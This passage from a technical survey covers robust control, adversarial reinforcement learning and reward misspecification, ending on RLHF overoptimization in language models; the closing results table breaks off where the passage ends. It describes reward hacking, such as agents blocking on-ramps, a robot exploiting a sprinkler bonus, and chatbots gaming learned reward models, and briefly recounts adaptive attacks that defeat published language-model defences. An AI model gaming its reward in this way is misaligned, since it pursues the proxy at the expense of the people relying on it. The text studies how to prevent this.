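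The last column gives the most energy that x and u can have per unit of disturbance energy. A steady push in one direction is the worst disturbance for LQR. With K = −1, the controller cancels each deviation in a single step, so every disturbance produces exactly twice its own energy in x and u, and none is worse than another of the same energy. The row for γ² = 2 is a limiting case, because p then equals γ². Below 2 the game has no solution, since the opponent can increase its objective without limit against any controller.

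This protection extends to model errors because the opponent can react to the state. If the opponent chooses w = 0.3x, the reactor behaves exactly as if a were 1.3 instead of 1. Random noise can't imitate a model error this way, as the training runs on Doyle's example showed.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies a controller that faces both random noise and an adversary with limited average energy. The problem reduces to LQR without the adversary and to H-infinity control without the noise.

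### Training the opponent

A walking robot isn't linear, so its designer can't use these formulas. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues instead trained both players by trial and error. They explicitly modeled the problem as H-infinity control, building on Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya's 2005 formulation.

Their argument for an adversary is that nobody can list every way in which a simulator might be wrong, but many errors have the same effect as an extra force. For example, higher friction acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. The adversary therefore pushes on chosen parts of the simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a two-legged walker. Training repeats two phases:

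1. Hold the adversary fixed and update the robot's policy to increase its reward.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the adversary to reduce that reward.

A limit on the size of the adversary's force replaces the penalty γ². Pinto and colleagues point out that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. Allowing such an adversary is like setting γ² below 2 in the reactor.

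"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts, with and without an adversary. On four walking, hopping and swimming tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average reward even when nothing disturbed the robot at test time. The best policies differed less. With an adversary, the best walker scored 5,854, up from 5,418, but the best hopper and the best swimmer scored slightly lower. Much of the benefit therefore came from having fewer bad training runs. The adversarially trained policies also lost less reward when the robot's mass or the friction changed.

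These experiments don't show that an adversary is better than domain randomization, because the comparison policies trained on a single nominal simulator. All the tests also took place in simulation. The adversary covers only errors that its forces can imitate, so it can represent friction by pushing on the foot but can't represent a faulty sensor.

Later work has also returned to the original game with an energy penalty. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses it to train a quadrotor controller, with both players acting at the same time.

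### Why alternating updates can fail

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the alternating method on linear quadratic games, which have known solutions. They used exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. Under standard conditions, every point in these games where both gradients are zero is a solution, so the method can't converge to a wrong answer. It can still fail, because the system may become unstable during training.

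For example, in the reactor with γ² = 3, the solution is K = −0.82. Suppose training starts from the LQR policy, K = −0.62, and the adversary learns first, using w = Lx. Against this policy, a steady push adds 3.62 to the control cost per unit of energy, while the adversary's penalty is only 3, so a larger L always helps the adversary. When L reaches 0.62, the adversary cancels the controller's correction, so deviations stop shrinking, the control cost becomes infinite, and training can't continue. The adversary has no best response to the starting policy, even though that policy is stable and optimal for the nominal reactor.

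Zhang and colleagues therefore require the starting policy to be robustly stabilizing, which roughly means that it is stable and its largest energy ratio is below γ². For the reactor at γ² = 3, any K between −0.71 and −1.13 qualifies.

Even a good start isn't enough if each player trains for too long against a fixed opponent. Their example is the system

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

with a running cost of x² + u² − 2.07w². The policy starts at u = 6.6x, which is robustly stabilizing, and the adversary converges to its best response, w = 2.56x. At this point the adversary pays about 13.6x² per step, which counts in the controller's favour. Now hold the adversary fixed and train the policy u = kx. Each step adds (1 + k² − 13.6)x² to the controller's cost. Once k falls below about 3.5 this is negative, so larger deviations lower the cost by making the adversary spend more. Training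 keeps reducing k, and at about 2.9 the system becomes unstable. An adversary that was still learning would have changed its response long before that.

The repair is a double loop:

1. Train the adversary until it reaches its best response to the current policy.
2. Make one small update to the policy against that response.
3. Go back to step 1, restarting the adversary from a setting at which the system is stable, such as w = 0.

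Each update now improves the policy's worst-case cost instead of its cost against an outdated opponent. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is robustly stabilizing and the updates are small enough, every later policy is also robustly stabilizing and the sequence converges to the solution of the game. But the method takes a lot of computation, because each small policy update requires training an adversary to convergence.

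*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) gives one way to deal with the starting condition. The method estimates the current policy's H-infinity norm, uses the double loop to solve a game at that level, obtains a policy with a lower norm, and repeats. In the reactor this would mean starting near γ² = 3.62, which the LQR policy can handle, and working down. The method needs a simulator but not the system's equations, and it extends to the structured errors that μ measures.

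### Instability in larger problems

These proofs no longer apply with neural networks and nonlinear robots. Gradient methods can also stop at points that don't solve the game, as Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) note in *RRLS*. Some researchers train against a population of adversaries to make this less likely.

The two players' tasks also differ in difficulty. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) observes that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning to destabilize it is easier than learning to stabilize it. An adversary that is too strong can make the final policy less robust. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a learning adversary keeps changing the conditions under which the policy trains, so the policy may never catch up.

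A common response is to restrain the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the adversary when the robot is already close to falling, so the adversary pushes hard mainly when the robot is steady. On a simulated walker, over five random seeds, this gave higher and more consistent returns than an adversary that ignored the risk of falling. Pushing harder when the robot was close to falling made training much worse.

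This helps because a robot that keeps falling learns little about walking. But the adversary no longer searches for the worst case, so the policy sees few hard pushes when it is most vulnerable. Its training record is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle them.

### Neural policies with a stability proof

Another option is to build the guarantee into the policy. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, do this for systems of the form

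dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖

The designer knows all the matrices. The disturbance w can be anything within the bound, so it can represent outside forces or errors in the linear model. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, solve a robust linear control problem. This gives a linear controller and a Lyapunov function V.
2. In each state, work out which actions make V fall at a chosen rate under every allowed disturbance.
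3. Let a neural network propose an action.
4. If the proposal is outside the set from step 2, replace it with the nearest action inside.

The set is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action. When D is zero, a single linear inequality defines the set, and step 4 is a short formula. Gradients pass through the correction, so the network can train with it in place, and the policy is stable during and after training.

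Donti and colleagues compared this with robust adversarial reinforcement learning and with the robust linear controller. Each table entry lists the average loss under ordinary dynamics, followed by the loss under a disturbance they optimized, within the bound, to do as much damage as possible. They trained the network in the last column with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Adversarial training | Robust linear controller | Network with corrected actions |
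|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic system, D = 0 | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic system, D ≠ 0 | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart and pole | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The adversarially trained policies diverged under allowed disturbances on two of the five tasks. The corrected network stayed stable on all five and had a lower ordinary loss than the linear controller on each, so it avoided much of the linear design's conservatism.

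The microgrid is an exception to the pattern. Its worst loss was 2.17 with adversarial training and 8.91 with the corrected network. The proof covers stability but does not cover cost.

The proof also depends on the bound for w. For the quadrotor and the pole, the bound comes from the error of a linear approximation and holds only near the balance point, so Donti and colleagues chose starting states from which the corrected policies would never leave that region. A third robust method, which re-solves an optimization problem as it runs, became unstable on the quadrotor because of numerical errors, even though its theory guaranteed stability.

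### Adversaries compared with randomization

The most recent broad comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), puts 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones into one library. Its main test covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all the standard ones, with five training runs per algorithm. It freezes each trained policy and runs it under 220 altered conditions, such as gravity or motor strength that is off by 10% to 40%. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert or other reference policy.

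Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew.

It is harder to say whether adversaries or randomization work better. Chen and colleagues group Pinto's method with domain randomization, because both alter the simulator, and report an average gain of 6.6 points over the underlying algorithms (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). A second group, mostly methods in which an adversary falsifies the robot's observations, gained a statistically indistinguishable 5.5 points (2.8 to 8.3).

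Tests of one kind of change at a time, on the one-legged hopper, separate the methods more clearly:

| Change at test time | Best online method |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Domain randomization |
| Delayed actions | Domain randomization |
| Observations | Observation adversary |
| Actions | Observation adversary |

Pinto's force adversary led in none of these categories, including dynamics, which it was designed for. But the winning methods differ in more than their source of robustness. The randomized policy uses SAC, a learning algorithm that generally did better than PPO on the walking and hopping tasks. The winning adversarial policy uses PPO with a memory of 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 1 million for the randomized policy. The results can therefore help in choosing between complete methods, but they don't isolate the effect of the adversary.

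Chen and colleagues score each method by its average performance over a fixed list of changes, which is close to what domain randomization optimizes. A method that improves only the worst case could score poorly on this average even if it works as intended.

The training settings again suggest that adversaries need to be limited. In a car-racing task, one version of Pinto's method gave the driver five blocks of updates for each one the adversary received, delayed the adversary's start, and set its force to zero half the time. Chen and colleagues don't explain these choices, which were presumably meant to keep the adversary from overwhelming the driver.

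Neither approach did well when several things went wrong at once. The strongest online policy, which had trained with an observation adversary, fell below half its normal score under combined changes to physics, timing and sensing or actuation. High average performance could also hide unsafe behaviour. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, domain randomization and SPiDR, the method that penalizes disagreement between simulators, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR kept joint strain within a set limit in 84% of them, while domain randomization exceeded the limit every time.

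### Search and certificate

Adversarial training and robust control both aim to reduce a policy's true worst-case cost over an uncertainty set, W, but adversarial training gives a lower bound on W and robust control gives an upper bound. If an adversary finds a condition with cost c, then W is at least c, whereas a proof can establish that W is at most B.

The LQR policy for the reactor shows how far the worst case found by testing can fall below the true worst case. Random noise produces 1.62 units of energy in x and u for each unit of disturbance, and a push that changes direction at every step produces 0.72. Someone who tested only these two would report a worst case of 1.62, but a steady push produces 3.62. The H-infinity calculation shows, without testing any pushes, that no disturbance can produce more than 3.62.

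A search that finds a disturbance that makes the policy fail is conclusive, but the value of a search that finds none depends on how good the search was. Keivan and colleagues face this problem when they estimate the H-infinity norm from simulations, because their estimate is typically too low and a designer needs an upper bound. The microgrid loss of 8.91 in the table from Donti and colleagues has the same limitation. A proof guarantees stability, but the loss comes from an optimized disturbance, and a better search might find a disturbance that causes a higher loss.

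Proofs can instead lead to needless conservatism, because B can be far above W. Search and proof are most useful together, as with the lower and upper bounds on μ, because a small gap between c and B means that both are close to W.

For language models, almost all the evidence of robustness comes from search. Developers use people or other models to find prompts that make a model misbehave, train the model on what they find, and search again. The uncertainty set is every text that a user, a web page or a software tool might give the model. The construction by Donti and colleagues needs a bound on the disturbance and a Lyapunov function, and it isn't clear what either would be for text.

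*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading an unsuccessful search for attacks can be. It re-examined twelve published defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions, including some that had trained the model on attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their search to each defence, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original attack success rates were therefore only lower bounds on the worst case.

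Testing a newly trained model on the attacks it trained against repeats the mistake of the alternating method, because it measures the policy against an opponent that no longer adapts to it. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attackers could adapt to the defence and how many attempts they had.

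## Uncertainty sets for a wrong reward function

The methods described so far deal mostly with errors in the dynamics and take the reward as correct. An uncertainty set of reward functions is harder to specify because measurements of the plant don't reveal errors in the reward. A simple feedback loop shows why the two kinds of error have different effects.

### Feedback corrects the plant but not the sensor

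Suppose a controller and a plant together amplify their input by a factor L, and a sensor reports h times the plant's output. The controller acts on the difference between the target and the sensor's reading. If the target is 1, the output settles at

L/(1 + Lh)

With L = 100 and h = 1, the output is 0.990. Halving the plant's strength lowers L to 50 and the output to 0.980, a drop of 1%. If instead the sensor reads 10% too high, h is 1.1 and the output falls to 0.901, a drop of 9%. The controller keeps the sensor's reading close to the target, so it makes up for a weak plant but reproduces the sensor's error.

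A stronger controller sharpens this contrast. As L grows, the output approaches 1/h, which depends only on the sensor. *Feedback systems and their effects*, a set of lecture notes, therefore recommends robust and stable sensors for loops with high gain. Stability margins don't show the difference, because stability depends on the product Lh. A sensor that reads 10% high affects stability the same way as a plant that is 10% too strong, but only the faulty sensor makes the loop settle far from the target.

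A reward function resembles the sensor, because an agent learns how well it is doing only through the reward. An agent that optimizes harder follows the reward more closely, including its errors. The analogy has at least three limits:

- A reward that is 10% too high everywhere is harmless, since it ranks all policies in the same order. The damage comes from errors that differ between states or actions.
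- The loop doesn't search for conditions in which the sensor is most wrong. An optimizer effectively does, because it gains from any state in which the reward is too high. The loss can therefore be far larger than the typical error.
- An engineer can check a thermometer against a better one. A designer often has no better instrument for measuring what they want.

### A definition of reward hacking

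*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a simulated highway on which a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy reward is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

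A definition of reward hacking has to exclude two other situations. An agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed will do terribly, but that reward was never a reasonable proxy. And if an agent merely does less well than it could have, most people wouldn't say it had hacked the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues handle both cases with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving.

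Their definitions use the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. A policy's return, up to a constant factor, is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure. The two definitions are:

- A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation coefficient with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
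- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The first definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely or never encounters. It deliberately departs from earlier work on robust Markov decision processes, which often limits the difference between the two rewards to a constant in every state. No modest constant would work in the traffic example, because a car that waits forever on a ramp has an unlimited commute time. Human drivers almost never do this, so the two rewards stay highly correlated under ordinary driving.

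### Penalizing unfamiliar behaviour

If the proxy is reliable only where the reference policy goes, it makes sense to optimize it without going far from there. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy π and the reference policy:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)²/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

This is zero if the two policies behave identically, and very large if the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does. Let p be the new policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Let t be the same quantity for the true reward. Then

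t ≥ (p − √(1 − r²) χ)/r

where χ is the square root of the divergence. If the right side is positive, the policy is certain to have a higher true return than the reference policy. Occupancy regularization maximizes p − √(1 − r²) χ, so a weaker correlation leads to a larger penalty. The algorithm is called ORPO, for occupancy-regularized policy optimization.

Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, but it compares action probabilities in each state instead of the resulting states. Over a long run, policies with similar action probabilities can reach very different states. In a diabetes simulator, for example, the proxy measures the cost of insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues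 prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in true return.

They tested both penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, these were a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. The tomato robot earns a proxy bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear to be watered. For the chatbot, the proxy is a small learned reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, where higher is better:

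| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

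Without a penalty, reward hacking occurs in every environment, and in the traffic environment the true return is about 25 times as bad as under the reference policy. Training with the occupancy penalty prevents this and improves on the reference policy in every environment. For the chatbot, the two penalties are identical because each answer counts as a single action and doesn't influence later prompts.

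These conditions favour the method because each entry uses the penalty strength with the best true return, and a designer who needs a proxy can't measure the true return to choose that strength. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty also yields only a small part of the improvement possible with the true reward.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO optimizes one proxy and penalizes distance. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from an uncertainty set instead. It contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy under the reference policy is r, and the agent maximizes its return under the worst of them. An opponent can find this worst reward exactly, without any search:

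1. Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the result P. Require the same mean and standard deviation of every reward R in the set. Other values would shift or stretch all the worst-case returns equally, so they wouldn't change which policy is best.
2. The conditions on R concern the reference policy, but the return concerns the new one. To express both as averages over the reference policy, let ρ(s, a) = μ_π(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a). The new policy's return is then the reference policy's average of ρR. This step is called a change of measure.
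3. Write R = rP + √(1 − r²) N. The correlation condition fixes the first part. The opponent can choose N freely, as long as N has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P.
4. Write ρ = 1 + pP + e, where p is the new policy's average of P, and e is whatever remains. The average of (ρ − 1)² is χ², so the average of e² is χ² − p².
5. The return is now rp plus √(1 − r²) times the average of eN. The opponent makes this as low as possible by choosing N exactly opposite to e, which makes the average of eN equal to −√(χ² − p²).

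The agent should therefore maximize

r p − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²)

Liu and colleagues obtain the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Their uncertainty set isn't convex, so a solution found this way could be only locally optimal. They rule this out by showing that the opponent's problem is equivalent to minimizing a linear function on a sphere, where the only stationary points are the global minimum and maximum.

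If the true reward is in the set, the formula is a lower bound on the improvement t, because t can't be below the minimum over the set. Since the formula gives the exact worst case, it is never below the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues and is usually above it. ORPO penalizes every departure from the reference policy, whereas the max-min objective subtracts p² and so exempts departures that increase the frequency of each action in proportion to its proxy reward. These departures are safe because they produce a gain of exactly rp under every reward in the set.

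### Three actions

A one-step problem makes the calculation concrete. The reference policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their raw proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5. Suppose that r = 0.5. With only three actions, the conditions on the mean, standard deviation and correlation leave exactly two possible reward functions:

| Action | Reference probability | Rescaled proxy P | True reward, case A | True reward, case B |
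|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | −0.74 | 0.24 | −0.98 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 1.02 |
| Third | 0.02 | 5.50 | 6.50 | −0.99 |

In case A, the third action is even better than its proxy reward indicates. In case B, the second action is the best, and the third is slightly worse than the first. The reference policy scores 0 in both cases, so the numbers are changes relative to it.

An agent that maximizes the proxy always plays the third action, which yields +6.50 in case A and −0.99 in case B. Its guaranteed change is therefore −0.99, and case B is reward hacking by the definition above. The max-min policy plays the second action with probability 0.83 and the third with probability 0.17, which yields +0.68 in both cases. If case A is true, this protection reduces the agent's gain from 6.50 to 0.68.

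With the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derive for r = 0.5, ORPO plays the third action somewhat more often, with probability 0.22. Its worst case is +0.58, although their bound guarantees only +0.39. Either method prevents reward hacking here, and the choice between them matters much less than the choice of r.

For any assumed correlation r below about 0.72, the max-min policy is the same mixture of the second and third actions. Above 0.72, it plays only the third. A designer who assumes r = 0.8 calculates a guaranteed gain of 1.81 from playing only the third action, but if the correlation is really 0.5, the result can be −0.99. Underestimating the correlation is safer because the worst-case value of any policy that raises the proxy return increases with r. A guarantee calculated for a low correlation therefore also holds if the true one is higher.

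Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's actions and using the lower end of a confidence interval. In this example, the estimate depends heavily on an action that occurs 2% of the time, and a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it. If that happened in case B, the proxy and the true reward would be perfectly correlated in the sample, because the second action scores higher than the first on both. The designer would conclude that the proxy is excellent and play the one action the sample left out. A larger sample would help, but the same problem returns with rarer actions.

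### Actions the reference policy never takes

If we add a fourth action that has a proxy reward of 100 but that the reference policy never takes, its true reward has no effect on the correlation, so true rewards of +100 and −1,000,000 for this action are both in the set. The max-min policy has to avoid the action completely, however high its proxy reward. The lower bound on improvement applies only if every action the new policy takes in a state is one that the reference policy sometimes takes in that state.

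Rare actions are almost as difficult. If the reference policy takes an action with probability ε, a standard deviation of 1 allows that action's reward to be as low as about −1/√ε. This is about −7 when the probability is 2%, and −1,000 when it is one in a million. The guarantee can therefore support doing more of what the reference policy already does fairly often, but it can't support a new strategy, whether that is blocking the on-ramps or a better way of merging that no human driver has tried.

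Having the reference policy act at random some of the time can widen the coverage. In the tomato environment, Liu and colleagues make 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement. Random actions do little harm in a simulated garden, but random doses of insulin could kill a patient.

In a large environment, it is also hard to know which actions are new. Both methods estimate ρ with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues report that in the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss on the traffic task stayed near 1.4, about the same as random guessing. With much more training in each round, the loss fell below 0.2. The original ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on state-action pairs that the better discriminator classified as new, while the max-min policy spent none. In the pandemic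 and glucose environments, the discriminator found no new behaviour under any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some.

### Max-min training in the same five environments

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO in these environments. For each one, they tried several values of r and compared worst-case returns, then chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for the tomatoes and the chatbot. The true returns in the next table are in the original units and can't be compared with those in the earlier table because the reference returns differ. The worst-case values are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0, and leave out behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

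| | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true return in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

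In all five environments, max-min training has a better worst case than ORPO and a higher true return than the reference policy. ORPO has a higher true return than max-min training in three of them, but in the pandemic simulator its true return is lower than the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking.

But all the worst-case values for max-min training are negative, so the lower bound doesn't rule out reward hacking in any of the five environments. The negative values also mean that training didn't find the true max-min policy, whose worst case can't be below 0 because the reference policy is always an option and has a worst case of 0. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, training started from a copy of the reference policy and ended with a lower worst case. One likely reason is error in the estimate of ρ. The estimate is the exponential of the discriminator's output,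 so moderate errors in the output become very large errors in ρ.

The true return depends on r as strongly as in the example with three actions. In the tomato environment, it is 8.24 at r = 0.4 but 0.16 at r = 0.7 and 0.13 at r = 0.1, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. In the traffic environment, only training with r = 0.3 or 0.4 gave a higher true return than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues ran max-min training with nine values of r in each environment except the chatbot, and the resulting policy had a higher true return than the reference policy in 13 of 36 cases. ORPO did so in 15 of 36, though its penalties covered only a narrow range.

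Poor optimization is a more plausible cause of the failures at low r than too much caution alone, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues give. A policy that truly maximized the worst case at low r would also be safe at higher correlations, so it shouldn't do worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate r when nothing is known about the true value. This advice fits the results for traffic and tomatoes but not those for glucose and the pandemic, where the trained policies beat the reference policy only when r was 0.7 or higher.

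A narrower set can reduce conservatism. In a second version of the method, every possible reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown, nonnegative weights. Against these rewards, the worst case becomes positive, at +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. These numbers would be guarantees if the list of features were complete, but the proxy's features omit commute time, which the true traffic reward depends on, and political cost, which the true pandemic reward includes. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the same policies with the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

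These policies still had good true returns. The pandemic policy's true return of −9.9 was the highest in that comparison. The second version therefore seems useful for training even when its guarantee fails. It also identifies the weights that hurt the policy most, which can help a designer find weak points in the proxy.

### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

Most other work on robust rewards defines the set as every reward within some distance of a base reward. Two of the same researchers, Zixuan Liu and Zizhan Zheng, object to this in a later paper, *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026), because rewards can be far apart and still rank all policies in the same order.

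The standard example is potential-based shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same next state and have rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. Shaping adds the same number to both rewards, so only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better. The possible pairs form a square, but replacing each pair with (r₁ − r₂, 0) reduces the square to a line segment.

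This step needs care because a max-min objective compares returns under different rewards. A constant that doesn't affect the ranking of policies under any single reward can still affect which reward is worst. On the original square, the worst pair is (0, 0), and every policy has a worst-case return of 0. On the line segment, a policy that takes the first action with probability q has a worst-case return of −q, so the agent should never take that action. If each pair is centred so that its two rewards add up to zero, the agent should toss a coin. Under minimax regret the constants cancel, so the coin toss is optimal in all three versions.

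Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by adding a common starting state and setting its potential to zero. Shaping then leaves every return unchanged, and they prove that each policy has the same worst-case return on the reduced set as on the full one. In their experiments, an extra term in the training loss enforces the zero-potential condition, so it holds only approximately.

The best robust policy is the same for the full and reduced sets, so any benefit from the reduced set has to come from easier training. An opponent that searches by gradient descent can waste steps on reward changes that don't affect behaviour, especially when its estimates are noisy. In a small grid world, a substantial share of the opponent's updates on the full set were of this kind. On the reduced set almost none were, and the resulting policy had a clearly higher worst-case return.

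For larger tasks the method doesn't need an explicit opponent. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards.
2. Train a neural network to find the potential that makes the shaped reward as small as possible, using the distance measure that defines the uncertainty set.
3. Replace the recorded rewards with the shaped ones.
4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm that also rewards randomness or penalizes distance from a reference policy.

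The last step can replace the opponent because, for two particular uncertainty sets, the worst-case return equals the ordinary return plus the randomness bonus or minus the distance penalty, up to a constant.

Across eight tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games, shaping increased the average return by 17.6% with the randomness bonus and by 39.0% with the distance penalty. The smallest gain on any task was 9% and the largest was 108%. These figures use the original reward, so they show that training improved but don't measure protection against a wrong reward.

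A test on a simulated two-legged walker is more relevant. Liu and colleagues randomly changed the training reward, which sometimes rewarded walking backwards, and then evaluated the policy with the original reward. With large changes, the average return was −188 with the learned shaping and −260 without it. Adding the removed component back in stages made the result steadily worse, which supports their explanation. A random potential gave −226 ± 37. But when the training reward is correct, the same walker scores about 3,400 with shaping and 2,900 without it. The altered reward wiped out all of that return in both cases, and shaping recovered only a small part of the loss.

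## Worst-case methods for learned reward models in language models

Chatbot developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns from this model's scores, including the mistaken ones. The methods in this section take the worst case over rewards or preferences, unlike adversarial training on prompts.

### From comparisons to a policy

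Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompts and record which response people prefer.
2. Fit a reward model r to these choices.
3. Train the policy to score highly on r without moving far from a reference policy, usually the same language model before this step.

Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is

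σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

A score difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Only differences affect how well the scores fit the data, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged.

Step 3 maximizes

E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over the policy's responses, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

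Suppose the reference policy gives concise answers 90% of the time and padded ones 10% of the time, and the reward model scores concise answers 0 and padded ones 1. The optimal policy gives padded answers 23% of the time when the penalty weight λ is 1, 45% when it is 0.5 and 94% when it is 0.2. If people actually dislike padding, a weaker penalty makes the chatbot worse.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is training against a reward model past the point where higher scores mean better responses. Leo Gao and colleagues made the first systematic study of it in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxies on its choices. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization has since appeared across training methods, and retraining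 the reward model on new feedback slows it, but by less each time.

For a current measurement, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps. The gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They measured both scores in standard deviations and calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold score didn't match. They also asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented studies and towns. The results are averages over three training runs:

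| Policy | Reward model | Unmatched share of gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

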